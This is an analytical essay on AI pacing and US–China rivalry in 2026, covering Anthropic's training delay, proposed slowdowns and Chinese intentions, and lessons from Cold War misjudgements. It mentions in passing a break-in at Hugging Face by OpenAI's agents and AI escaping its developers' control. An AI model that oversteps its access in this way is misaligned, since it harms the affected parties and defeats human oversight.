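On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. No particular incident prompted it. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than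 a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Amodei still opposes a pause. He considers it infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei answers the worry about China by supporting three bills aimed at slowing China down, and by arguing that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but finds that the essay does not explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would discover that it could not.

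The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because engineers can keep improving their methods during the delay, with help from existing models, so the later training run should produce a better model than the earlier one would have.

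By this estimate, delaying the start of one company's training run does very little to slow AI. A government-led slowdown could do more, because a government could restrict the research itself and bind every American company at once. Amodei's second essay proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project expects that such a rule, if it started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

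The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further, proposing that the government start with a mandatory, temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for customers. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation.

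All these estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and the figure for the training delay does not show how China would respond to a national slowdown. The figure also does not measure everything the six-week delay might achieve. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic told investors in October it was delaying a training run to protect its models better against theft. If the extra protection works, it could preserve the American lead even though the delay itself barely slows progress. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company can confirm the original date or the new one.

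Voluntary delays are also a weak basis for national policy, since a company can end them at any time. When companies announced earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Smaller powers that stay out

Most governments could not win a race to AGI. The United States alone has 74 per cent of the world's compute, according to a White House figure that Kumari cites. A smaller power that stays out of frontier development saves a great deal of money, gives nobody a reason to fear its programme and avoids hosting data centres that an enemy might attack. But it remains exposed to whatever the leading countries build, including an AI that escapes their control.

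Abstaining also gives up influence. Kumari expects the countries that control the best models and the most chips to have the greatest say over the rules. A government without frontier laboratories may have few engineers who understand the newest systems from the inside, so it has to rely on foreign companies' accounts of what their models can do. Much of the profit, and the tax on it, goes abroad.

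A country's dependence on foreign AI varies with the models it uses. The best American models run on their developers' computers, so the company or the US government can cut off a foreign hospital or ministry, or change the terms of access. Many Chinese models are free to download, and according to a report Kumari cites, Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. Nobody can take back a copy already running in a country's own data centre, but the developers can stop releasing new models, and a user can't easily tell whether a model contains a hidden weakness. Running a large model also takes advanced chips, which leaves the user dependent on American export policy.

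A smaller power can reduce this dependence without joining the race. It could train its own models a year or two behind the leaders, when methods and training materials are much cheaper, which is the same advantage Chinese companies have as followers. Those models would be too weak to compete at the frontier but might be good enough to keep public services running if a foreign supplier withdrew. It could also build expertise in testing, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute.

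Some countries that stay out of the race can still affect how fast both superpowers move, because they supply essential parts of the AI chip industry. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI processors use. If these governments used that leverage, however, they would invite retaliation.

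In return for giving up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries received recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Countries that stay out of frontier AI have no comparable agreement. They could ask for one while the United States still needs their help to enforce its chip controls. The most useful terms would be guaranteed access to models and prompt warning of serious incidents.

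## Is China racing to superintelligence, and what does China believe about the United States?

Whether the United States should match China, offset its progress, bargain or hold back depends partly on what China is trying to do. Public evidence up to December 2026 suggests that the Chinese government wants AI used everywhere, wants to stop depending on foreign chips, and will not slow down. Several Chinese companies openly aim for AGI or superintelligence, but there is no public sign of a state project to build superintelligence before the United States does.

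That conclusion could go out of date quickly, because much of the best-known evidence comes from 2025 and official language about AI changed during 2026. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk presented the disagreement as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. It judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy.

### What the government has planned

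China's main AI programme is AI Plus, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists six areas through which the programme aims to spread AI: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. AI devices, agents and applications are supposed to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). These targets measure how widely people use AI, and China could meet both without building a model any stronger than today's. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes similarly economic goals for 2030, including a $100 billion AI industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value to other industries.

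A published plan is good evidence of where ministries, provinces and state banks will put their effort, but weaker evidence of what China is not doing, because a government would leave a secret superintelligence project out of it. AI Plus also leaves room for larger aims, since its science programme includes automated research and engineering, which could extend to AI research.

The ChinaTalk debaters disagreed about what the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, meant in spring 2023 when it stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The Believer thought this showed serious long-term ambition. The Skeptic replied that the term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that the party newspaper *People's Daily* soon explained it as systems able to do several kinds of task. The industry ministry then made AGI a priority in a funding round,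 but the projects it described were data centres with 1,024 chips, and it grouped AGI with the Metaverse. The funding round is better evidence than the phrase, because the ministry had to decide what the term meant before funding projects.

Official statements from 2026 mostly fit the Skeptic's account. In January Xi Jinping called AI an epochal transformation but warned provincial governments against treating it as a race in spending and subsidies, according to Telepolis' *Tego się już nie zatrzyma. Chiny mówią, że to epokowy przełom*. In June Yang Jianlei argued in the party journal *Red Flag Manuscripts* that people want AI as a tool of production and not as a separate "mind", and warned that treating it as something more mysterious could lead to strategic misjudgement (*人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, 2026).

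On 24 October the State Council told provinces to keep AI Plus "employment-friendly", Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. It asked for a "steady and cautious" approach in labour-intensive industries and for risk assessments of projects that could destroy many jobs. This shows that Beijing will delay the use of AI to protect social stability. It is weaker evidence about Beijing's approach to superintelligence, because rules on using AI in factories do not restrict research laboratories.

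### Money and chips

Chinese companies spend heavily on AI, but far less than American ones. In early 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $17.5 billion a year. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Chinese state money does not make up the difference. The Bank of China's January 2025 programme offers 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but it also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

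These totals are poor evidence of intention, because a country can race and still be outspent. ChinaTalk's Believer argued that Chinese companies would build huge clusters if American export controls let them buy the chips. The Skeptic answered that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across small data centres, many of which were underused. If Chinese investors or officials had expected AGI soon, some would probably have gathered the chips in one place. How a country distributes scarce chips is a better guide to its priorities than its total spending, though the Skeptic's evidence is now almost two years old.

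Beijing's treatment of imported chips is more revealing. Brookings reports that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to favour its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would have wanted every H200 it could get. Giving up computing power now to rely less on foreign chips later makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest.

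A less reassuring possibility is that Chinese officials limited H200 imports because they feared Washington would cut off the chip again once Chinese companies relied on it. RAND describes these companies as having to choose between faster progress on models and resilience to sanctions. A government planning a ten-year race might also choose resilience, so the import limits are strong evidence against a sprint but only weak evidence against a longer race.

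### What the companies want

The clearest statements of ambition come from company founders. By early 2025, ChinaTalk had collected statements including "Our destination is AGI", from DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, described research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal, arguing that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. In September 2025, Wu presented a roadmap that runs past AGI to superintelligence. Other executives were more doubtful, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI.

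By late 2026 some Chinese developers were also talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself. Zhipu hoped for a "fully self-training" model, and jacquesthibs reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to be coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

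These remarks are good evidence of what the founders want, though founders also have to attract investors and staff. They are much weaker evidence of what the state wants. When Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, the Believer saw official recognition of DeepSeek's goal. The Skeptic pointed out that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the most prestigious seats at the meeting with Xi. In that year's work report, the government promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones and computers, but did not mention a project to build AGI.

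Ambitions for Chinese AI also differ from what researchers do in practice. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Tencent's Yao Shunyu said that Chinese researchers prefer problems with less risk of failure, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). He said they can usually reproduce a method within months once someone has proved it works, but few want to work on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows what will work.

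That is how a fast follower behaves, but Yao regards it as a weakness. Yang, writing in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, also complains of "follower-style innovation" and says China must solve the problem of moving from following to leading. China may therefore intend to lead even though it currently follows.

### Open models and distillation

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and Beijing encourages this. In November 2026, China's internet regulator co-hosted a conference with open source as its main theme. A government that regarded those models as decisive weapons would probably stop companies from giving them away.

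Still, giving models away also suits a company that is behind. According to Brookings, Chinese companies use free models to attract developers and then sell them related services. A company that took the lead could charge for its model instead, and some Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed. Open release was therefore stronger evidence against a race in 2025 than it is now.

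Some Chinese developers also accept limits on what their models can do. Colville reports that Moonshot removed dangerous cybersecurity data from a model, though it still scored within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. A company racing regardless of the risks would be reluctant to remove useful data.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distillation attacks, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar attacks. If the accusations are right, these laboratories want to catch up badly enough to break their rivals' rules. But distillation mainly helps a developer approach the level of a stronger model, so it is weak evidence of an attempt to reach superintelligence first. It also reveals little about Beijing's intentions unless the state organised it. Brookings attributes only part of the Chinese laboratories' success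 to distillation, because they also publish their own innovations.

### Warnings without a slowdown

Chinese leaders and party publications warned about AI several times in 2026. Xi spoke in June of the danger of a "loss of control" and said in July that countries must keep AI under human control, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

Xi may regard an uncontrollable AI as a threat to China, which would give him a reason to cooperate. He may also be making China's case for a leading role in global governance. Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026) reports that China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members at the July conference where he spoke. In his speech, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, which did not suggest a slower pace. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*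 (2026), a commentary on the speech published on *Qiushi*'s website, says that steadiness without speed is stagnation and speed without steadiness is recklessness.

Later that month the same website ran *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), an article on the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. Zhong writes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that the chance is 10 to 20 per cent. He also blames America's market-led approach for the incident and insists that refusing to develop AI is never the answer. The article is probably both an honest expression of alarm and a criticism of a rival.

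Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a more detailed account on 13 September. His main worry is that "hostile forces" will use AI to spread rumours and threaten the party's rule. He also discusses cyberattacks, foreign spies and Chinese users who leak secrets by typing them into foreign AI products, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He does not mention human extinction, as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out.

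Chen, the security minister, calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers, and wants national mobilisation and more research on chips. This counts against the interpretation that his preoccupation with rumours and spies means he is not thinking about superintelligence at all. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, connects security with AI competition, arguing that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve party control. A party with that priority would fear both an AI that nobody could control and one that the United States controlled.

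On 16 November, the journal *Qiushi* warned that after an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others think the article may express only the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also understand the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

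It nevertheless complicates the sceptics' case, which rests partly on the claim that China's leaders do not expect superintelligence soon. If they now take an intelligence explosion seriously, they have a new reason both to be cautious and to try to reach superintelligence before the Americans. ChinaTalk's Believer argued in 2025 that nobody fears an AI they consider impossible. Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, expected China to start racing once its leaders took superintelligence seriously.

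Beijing's refusal to slow down is weak evidence that it is racing to superintelligence, because a government that wanted to catch up or to put AI in every factory would also refuse. Leia Wang, a scholar at Carnegie, told CBS News that Chinese officials see calls for a slower pace as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance".

### How the sceptical case has aged

People who doubt that China is racing to superintelligence and people who believe it is often answer different questions. In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Brookings made a similar case in 2026, describing races in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars and robots. Both pieces are mainly about China's aims.

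Much of the opposing case is about what China could achieve, or the consequences if it succeeded. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) credited China with a "lethal combination" of talent, political will and long-term investment, and warned that a decisive Chinese advantage would end American economic and military dominance. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushed AI regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China". These may be good reasons to prepare for Chinese success, but they are not evidence that Beijing has decided to pursue superintelligence.

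ChinaTalk said its verdict might change if the government or major investors started pooling resources radically and also changed their public tone. The tone has since changed, as *Qiushi*'s article and the companies' talk of self-improvement show, but there is still no public sign of the pooling. The Skeptic's argument has therefore held up better for the government than for the companies. ChinaTalk also thought the question itself was flawed, because founders, investors and officials in China want different things.

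### How American strategy looks from China

Chinese officials also have to guess at American intentions. Their published views need to be read with some care, because state media and party journals print what the leadership permits, and China's English-language magazines are written partly to persuade foreigners. Articles the party writes for its own officials are probably a better guide to what the leadership wants those officials to believe.

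Those articles present export controls as containment. Fu Xiaoqiang heads the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with links to the intelligence services. His article appeared on the front page of *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, on 26 November, ten days after Washington announced its rule on rented chips. In it, he accused unnamed countries of using technological superiority to contain their adversaries. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he listed their methods as decoupling economies, breaking supply chains and applying national laws abroad. Fu wants China to stockpile strategic materials, rely less on foreign technology and prepare for the worst case, much as American supporters of matching advise Washington to do.

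Chen expects worse if the United States stays ahead, warning that countries with an advantage in AI may "monopolise" industry standards and build closed systems, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. Yang is more hopeful. In *Red Flag Manuscripts*, he admits that China still depends on others for high-end training chips, but argues that the blockade will push it to find a better path than the West's "brute-force aesthetics" of piling up computing power and electricity. Both views imply that China should build its own chips as fast as it can.

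American talk of winning, such as Trump's promise to keep the United States well ahead, strengthens the impression that the United States is trying to contain China. In Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná describes the result as something like a technological security dilemma, in which American restrictions make China seek self-reliance and Chinese progress then persuades Washington to tighten them. He adds that the race serves American companies, which cite China when they argue for data centres and light regulation.

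Some Chinese scholars see American AI as less formidable. According to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang Yuhao argues in the policy journal *Cultural Aspect* that huge American spending has produced few productivity gains outside the technology industry. An official who agreed with Jiang might see the American race as a costly mistake that China need not copy, while one who agreed with Fu would see it as a threat.

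American appeals for safety meet particular suspicion in China. In June 2026 Anthropic called for leading laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together if they could check on one another. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had filed to go public three days earlier and released a more powerful model five days later. It also cites a report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use the company's AI and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's two limits on military use, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mostly protect Americans.

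The Fudan researchers conclude that no major state will voluntarily restrict itself and that states might use a pause to compete with each other. They also doubt that anyone could verify a pause, because companies can train models secretly in private data centres. They quote American critics who share their suspicion and accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its market position. The timing of a share sale does not show that the company's warning is wrong.

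Amodei's September essay made the Chinese suspicion easier to sustain, because he wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" while they slowed down. China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global governance.

Chinese state media are more receptive to warnings about the danger itself. The state newspaper *Global Times* relayed warnings from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig (2026), *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). In January *People's Daily* published a conversation about superintelligence with the safety researcher Zeng Yi (Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能*). Zeng has since written that the risk of human extinction is "growing by the day". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might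 be the wrong way to engage Chinese companies and officials. She suggested starting with practical work, such as sharing cybersecurity methods and keeping AI away from terrorists.

### What would separate a racer from a follower

A racer wants to reach superintelligence first. A fast follower waits for others to prove a method works and then copies it quickly, while a state focused on deployment mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy. The three would act differently in several ways that outsiders can at least partly observe.

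| What to watch | Racer | Fast follower | State focused on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of chips | Gathers them in a few enormous training clusters, even if other users go short | Lets laboratories build clusters large enough to repeat proven methods | Spreads them across data centres that serve businesses and the public |
| Imported chips | Buys all it can | Buys what its laboratories need to keep up | Limits imports that hurt domestic chipmakers |
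| Research | Funds risky new methods and AI that automates AI research | Waits for others to prove a method | Adapts existing models to factories and hospitals |
| Best models | Keeps them secret | Often releases them to win users | Encourages wide release |
| Rules that cause delay | Exempts the leading laboratories | Relaxes them when the gap grows | Enforces them to protect stability |
| An American slowdown | Speeds up to take the lead | Slows down too, once it has less to copy | Changes little |

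The strongest sign of a race would be a decision to take chips from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance and give them to one national project. That decision would damage AI Plus and some of China's most successful companies, so a government that mainly wanted economic growth would be unlikely to make it. A secret project would be harder to spot, but it might leave traces such as prominent researchers who suddenly stop publishing or a large new demand for electricity with no obvious customer.

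Chip shortages make these signs harder to read, because a country that is racing without enough chips may look like one that is only following. The best time to watch is therefore when the shortage eases. If Chinese factories produce many more advanced chips, the case that China is racing becomes weaker if most of them go to running models for customers, and much stronger if most go to a few laboratories working on self-improving AI.

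China's limits on H200 imports and its employment rules fit a state focused on deployment, while distillation and Yao's account of research habits fit a fast follower. Zhipu's work on self-training models and the shift to closed models look more like racing, but both are decisions by companies. A Chinese analyst who applied the table to the United States would also get a mixed result. American companies build enormous clusters, keep their best models closed and use AI to speed up AI research, while their government allows the sale of advanced chips to its main rival.

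## How governments come to misjudge a rival

Such signs help only officials who let evidence change their minds, and many do not. Governments have both overestimated and underestimated rivals' hostility, though Jervis concluded in 1988 that they overestimate it more often. Poor spying explains some of these mistakes, but many others come from habits of thought that mislead even clever, well-informed people.

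### Habits that mislead

Officials tend to see a rival as more centralised than it is. Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), and again in his 1976 book, that people take others' behaviour to be more planned and coordinated than it is. Officials know about the quarrels and blunders in their own government, but they see only the results of those in a rival government, which can look like parts of a plan.

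Governments can mistake a rival's separate decisions for a coordinated plan. An analyst in Beijing who sees a single plan behind American decisions to sell H200 chips to China and to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented ones might conclude that Washington wants those companies to depend on American chips before cutting them off. More likely, American officials disagree with each other. Similarly, an American official may treat a new DeepSeek model as a move by Beijing when it was mostly DeepSeek's decision. Jervis also noticed that people exaggerate their own importance in a rival's plans. China's AI Plus programme is largely about China's own economy, but a reader in Washington can easily take each of its targets as a challenge to the United States.

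Governments also assume that their own peaceful aims are obvious. Jervis cites John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, who said of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, "He knows we are not aggressors." An official who believes this will struggle to see a rival's new weapons as anything but preparation for aggression. Jervis suggested that the longer people work on a plan, the clearer its purpose seems to them and the more they expect others to see it. When the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, its officials described the restrictions as a high fence around a "small yard" of military technology. The rules also kept the best chips from ordinary Chinese technology companies, and Beijing saw them as an attempt to hold back its whole economy.

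People fit new evidence to old beliefs. In 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and said he would rather have the men on guard duty than making atomic bombs. A larger Soviet army would hardly have reassured him either. It can be reasonable to discount one friendly act by a government with a bad record, but a belief that no evidence could change is no longer an assessment. Someone convinced that China is racing can explain free models as a bid to capture the world market and closed models as secrecy. They can also explain buying Nvidia chips as stockpiling and refusing them as preparation for a longer race.

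Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival reasons as one would in its place. On 19 September 1962, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because the move would be very risky and unlike past Soviet policy. Some of the missiles were already on the island, and an American spy plane photographed them on 14 October. With AI, a Californian engineer who expects superintelligence within three years may assume that China's leaders expect it too and are acting on that belief. A Chinese official who thinks of AI as a tool for factories may not believe that Americans mean what they say about superintelligence.

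Worst-case planning can lead a government to overestimate a rival. Suppose analysts are unsure how many chips a rival has, how efficiently it uses them and what share of them trains its best model. If they cautiously raise each figure by half, their estimate of the compute behind that model will be about 3.4 times their best guess (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). A military planner may want that higher figure, but a minister who sees only the final number could mistake it for the analysts' best guess.

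### What leaders notice and what agencies count

Mearsheimer's offensive realism implies that all governments should assume the worst about their rivals, but the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo found that leaders often do not. She used more than 30,000 documents to examine how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union, first in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and then at greater length in her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014).

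She tested two common theories. One is that governments infer a rival's aims from its military strength. The other is that they ignore words and rely on actions that involve risk or sacrifice, such as invading a country or withdrawing from one. Neither theory fitted well. Leaders relied on vivid experiences, especially meetings with the other side's leader, and on evidence that suited their existing views. Intelligence agencies relied on counting weapons, which was what they knew best.

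In February 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. Although Brzezinski was a hawk and the Soviet Union was building up its forces, the table left out the build-up. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind. He took it partly as a personal betrayal, because he thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at a summit in Vienna that June. But his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the invasion an aberration. The intelligence agencies instead judged Soviet aims by the balance of forces, and those that thought the Soviet military stronger also thought Soviet aims more aggressive.

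Reagan became convinced by mid-1988 that Soviet intentions had changed. The withdrawal from Afghanistan and Mikhail Gorbachev's political reforms were sacrifices of the kind that should matter under the second theory. But Reagan gave great weight to his liking for Gorbachev, and to small favours such as exit permits for people whose names he had handed over. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, never changed his view. The agencies did not revise their estimates of Soviet aims until mid-1989. In an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

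Personal impressions served Reagan well but misled Neville Chamberlain. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister wrote that "here was a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. He gave up that belief only when Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. The British chiefs of staff, who counted German divisions and aircraft, did little better, estimating in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

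Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project how many weapons the Soviet Union would build, then used those projections as evidence of its intentions. Analysts of Chinese AI could easily make the same mistake. If they assumed a race, they would expect Beijing to pool its chips, infer that it had a stronger model, and then cite that inference as evidence of a race.

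She did not try to establish whether each observer was right. All three of her cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, because dictatorships rarely open their archives, so her study is weak evidence about how Beijing judges Washington. The pattern is still a warning for Washington. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. If Trump resembles his predecessors, he will judge Xi's aims largely from those meetings while his agencies count chips and data centres. The president and his agencies may then reach different conclusions without ever discussing the same evidence.

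### Why AI is harder to read than missiles

Counting worked for missiles because a silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could check the missile limits of the 1970s, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. A count of a rival's chips still gives a rough upper limit on what it can do, but that limit rises whenever engineers find a more efficient method.

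Test scores do not reliably show how capable a rival's AI is. Estimates of the American lead differ so widely that officials can find one to support speeding up or relaxing, whichever they prefer. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers watch and can train models to do well on them, so a high score may overstate what a model can do on other tasks.

Companies may also be holding back stronger models, and a foreign government has to guess how strong they are. A frightened government will probably overestimate them, while a complacent one may assume the last public release is the best its rival can do and be badly surprised by the next.

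The overlap between civilian and military AI work makes it easier for observers to fit evidence to their beliefs. A large purchase of chips is consistent with almost any aim, so it will seem to confirm whatever the observer already thinks. Soviet missiles were less ambiguous evidence during the Cold War, since an analyst who thought the Soviet Union was peaceful still had to explain why it had them.

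### Errors in both directions

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was already at work. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the research continued on a small scale.

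The belief that Germany had a large atomic bomb programme helped to justify the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after that belief proved wrong. By early 1944, British intelligence doubted that the German programme was large. The Americans wanted firmer proof, which they got in November 1944 when Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission, seized a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left soon afterwards because the reason for building the bomb had gone. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

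The "missile gap" was an American overestimate of how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In 1961 the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles ready to fire, and the United States had several dozen.

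Spy planes had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to show how many missile launchers it had. The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960, and by September 1961 later satellites had photographed enough of the country for the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The correction took nearly four years, and Washington still went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet leadership was now plainly behind and had a strong reason to catch up.

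American officials then made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet forces. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the Soviet Union had given up trying to match the American missile force. But the Soviet Union went from roughly 200 intercontinental missiles in 1964 to about 1,300 by 1970, when the United States had 1,054. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter took 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from American defence secretaries' annual statements and compared them with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Each forecast gave a range. The low end never exceeded the actual number, the middle exceeded it only twice, and even the high end reached it only nine times.

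Wohlstetter wanted to refute the belief that Washington always exaggerates the Soviet threat, and on missile numbers he did. His critics answered that he had started counting after the missile gap and left out weapons that Americans had overestimated. In the 1960s, for example, some analysts mistook a Soviet air defence network for a missile defence. The missile forecasts were probably too low because officials remembered the missile gap and assumed that Moscow would settle for the smaller force they thought sensible. Analysts could use satellite photographs to correct the count each year as new silos appeared, but not to correct the forecasts, which depended on silos that Moscow had not yet started to build.

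Within a decade, the same government badly overestimated Soviet missile building and then badly underestimated it. A fixed correction, such as always halving the alarming figure, would have made the second mistake worse. It also would not have helped with the Soviet germ-weapons programme, whose size Western governments failed to recognise for years.

In each case physical evidence settled the matter, whether captured papers, satellite photographs or a defector. With AI, no camera can show a government what a rival's data centre is training, and the government may have less time to correct a mistake. If a rival's models improved as much in six months as missiles did in ten years, a correction that took four years would come far too late. This is a reason to look hard for evidence early.

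### Three days in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and urging Washington to keep advanced chips from China. By Monday, Beijing had condemned the essay as an American plan to hold China back, and Trump had attacked the campaign against AI as helpful to China.

In an editorial on Sunday, the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). As evidence it listed three of his proposals, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026): a ban on selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. China's commerce ministry then called the essay "further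 proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, observes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy.

This closely fits Jervis's point about centralisation. The supposed proof of Washington's plan was a proposal by Amodei, but Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the day the editorial appeared. Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that on Monday he mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" and boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei's company from doing bad things.

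Irene Zhang (2026) writes in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that political analysts in Beijing read the same posts and papers as Americans do, but look for a coordinated plot against China and miss both the sincere beliefs and the infighting behind American policy. In Seoul that summer, she told a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei believes in democracy and thinks AI will bring enormous power, so he wants democracies to have it first. The man was baffled that this was the whole explanation.

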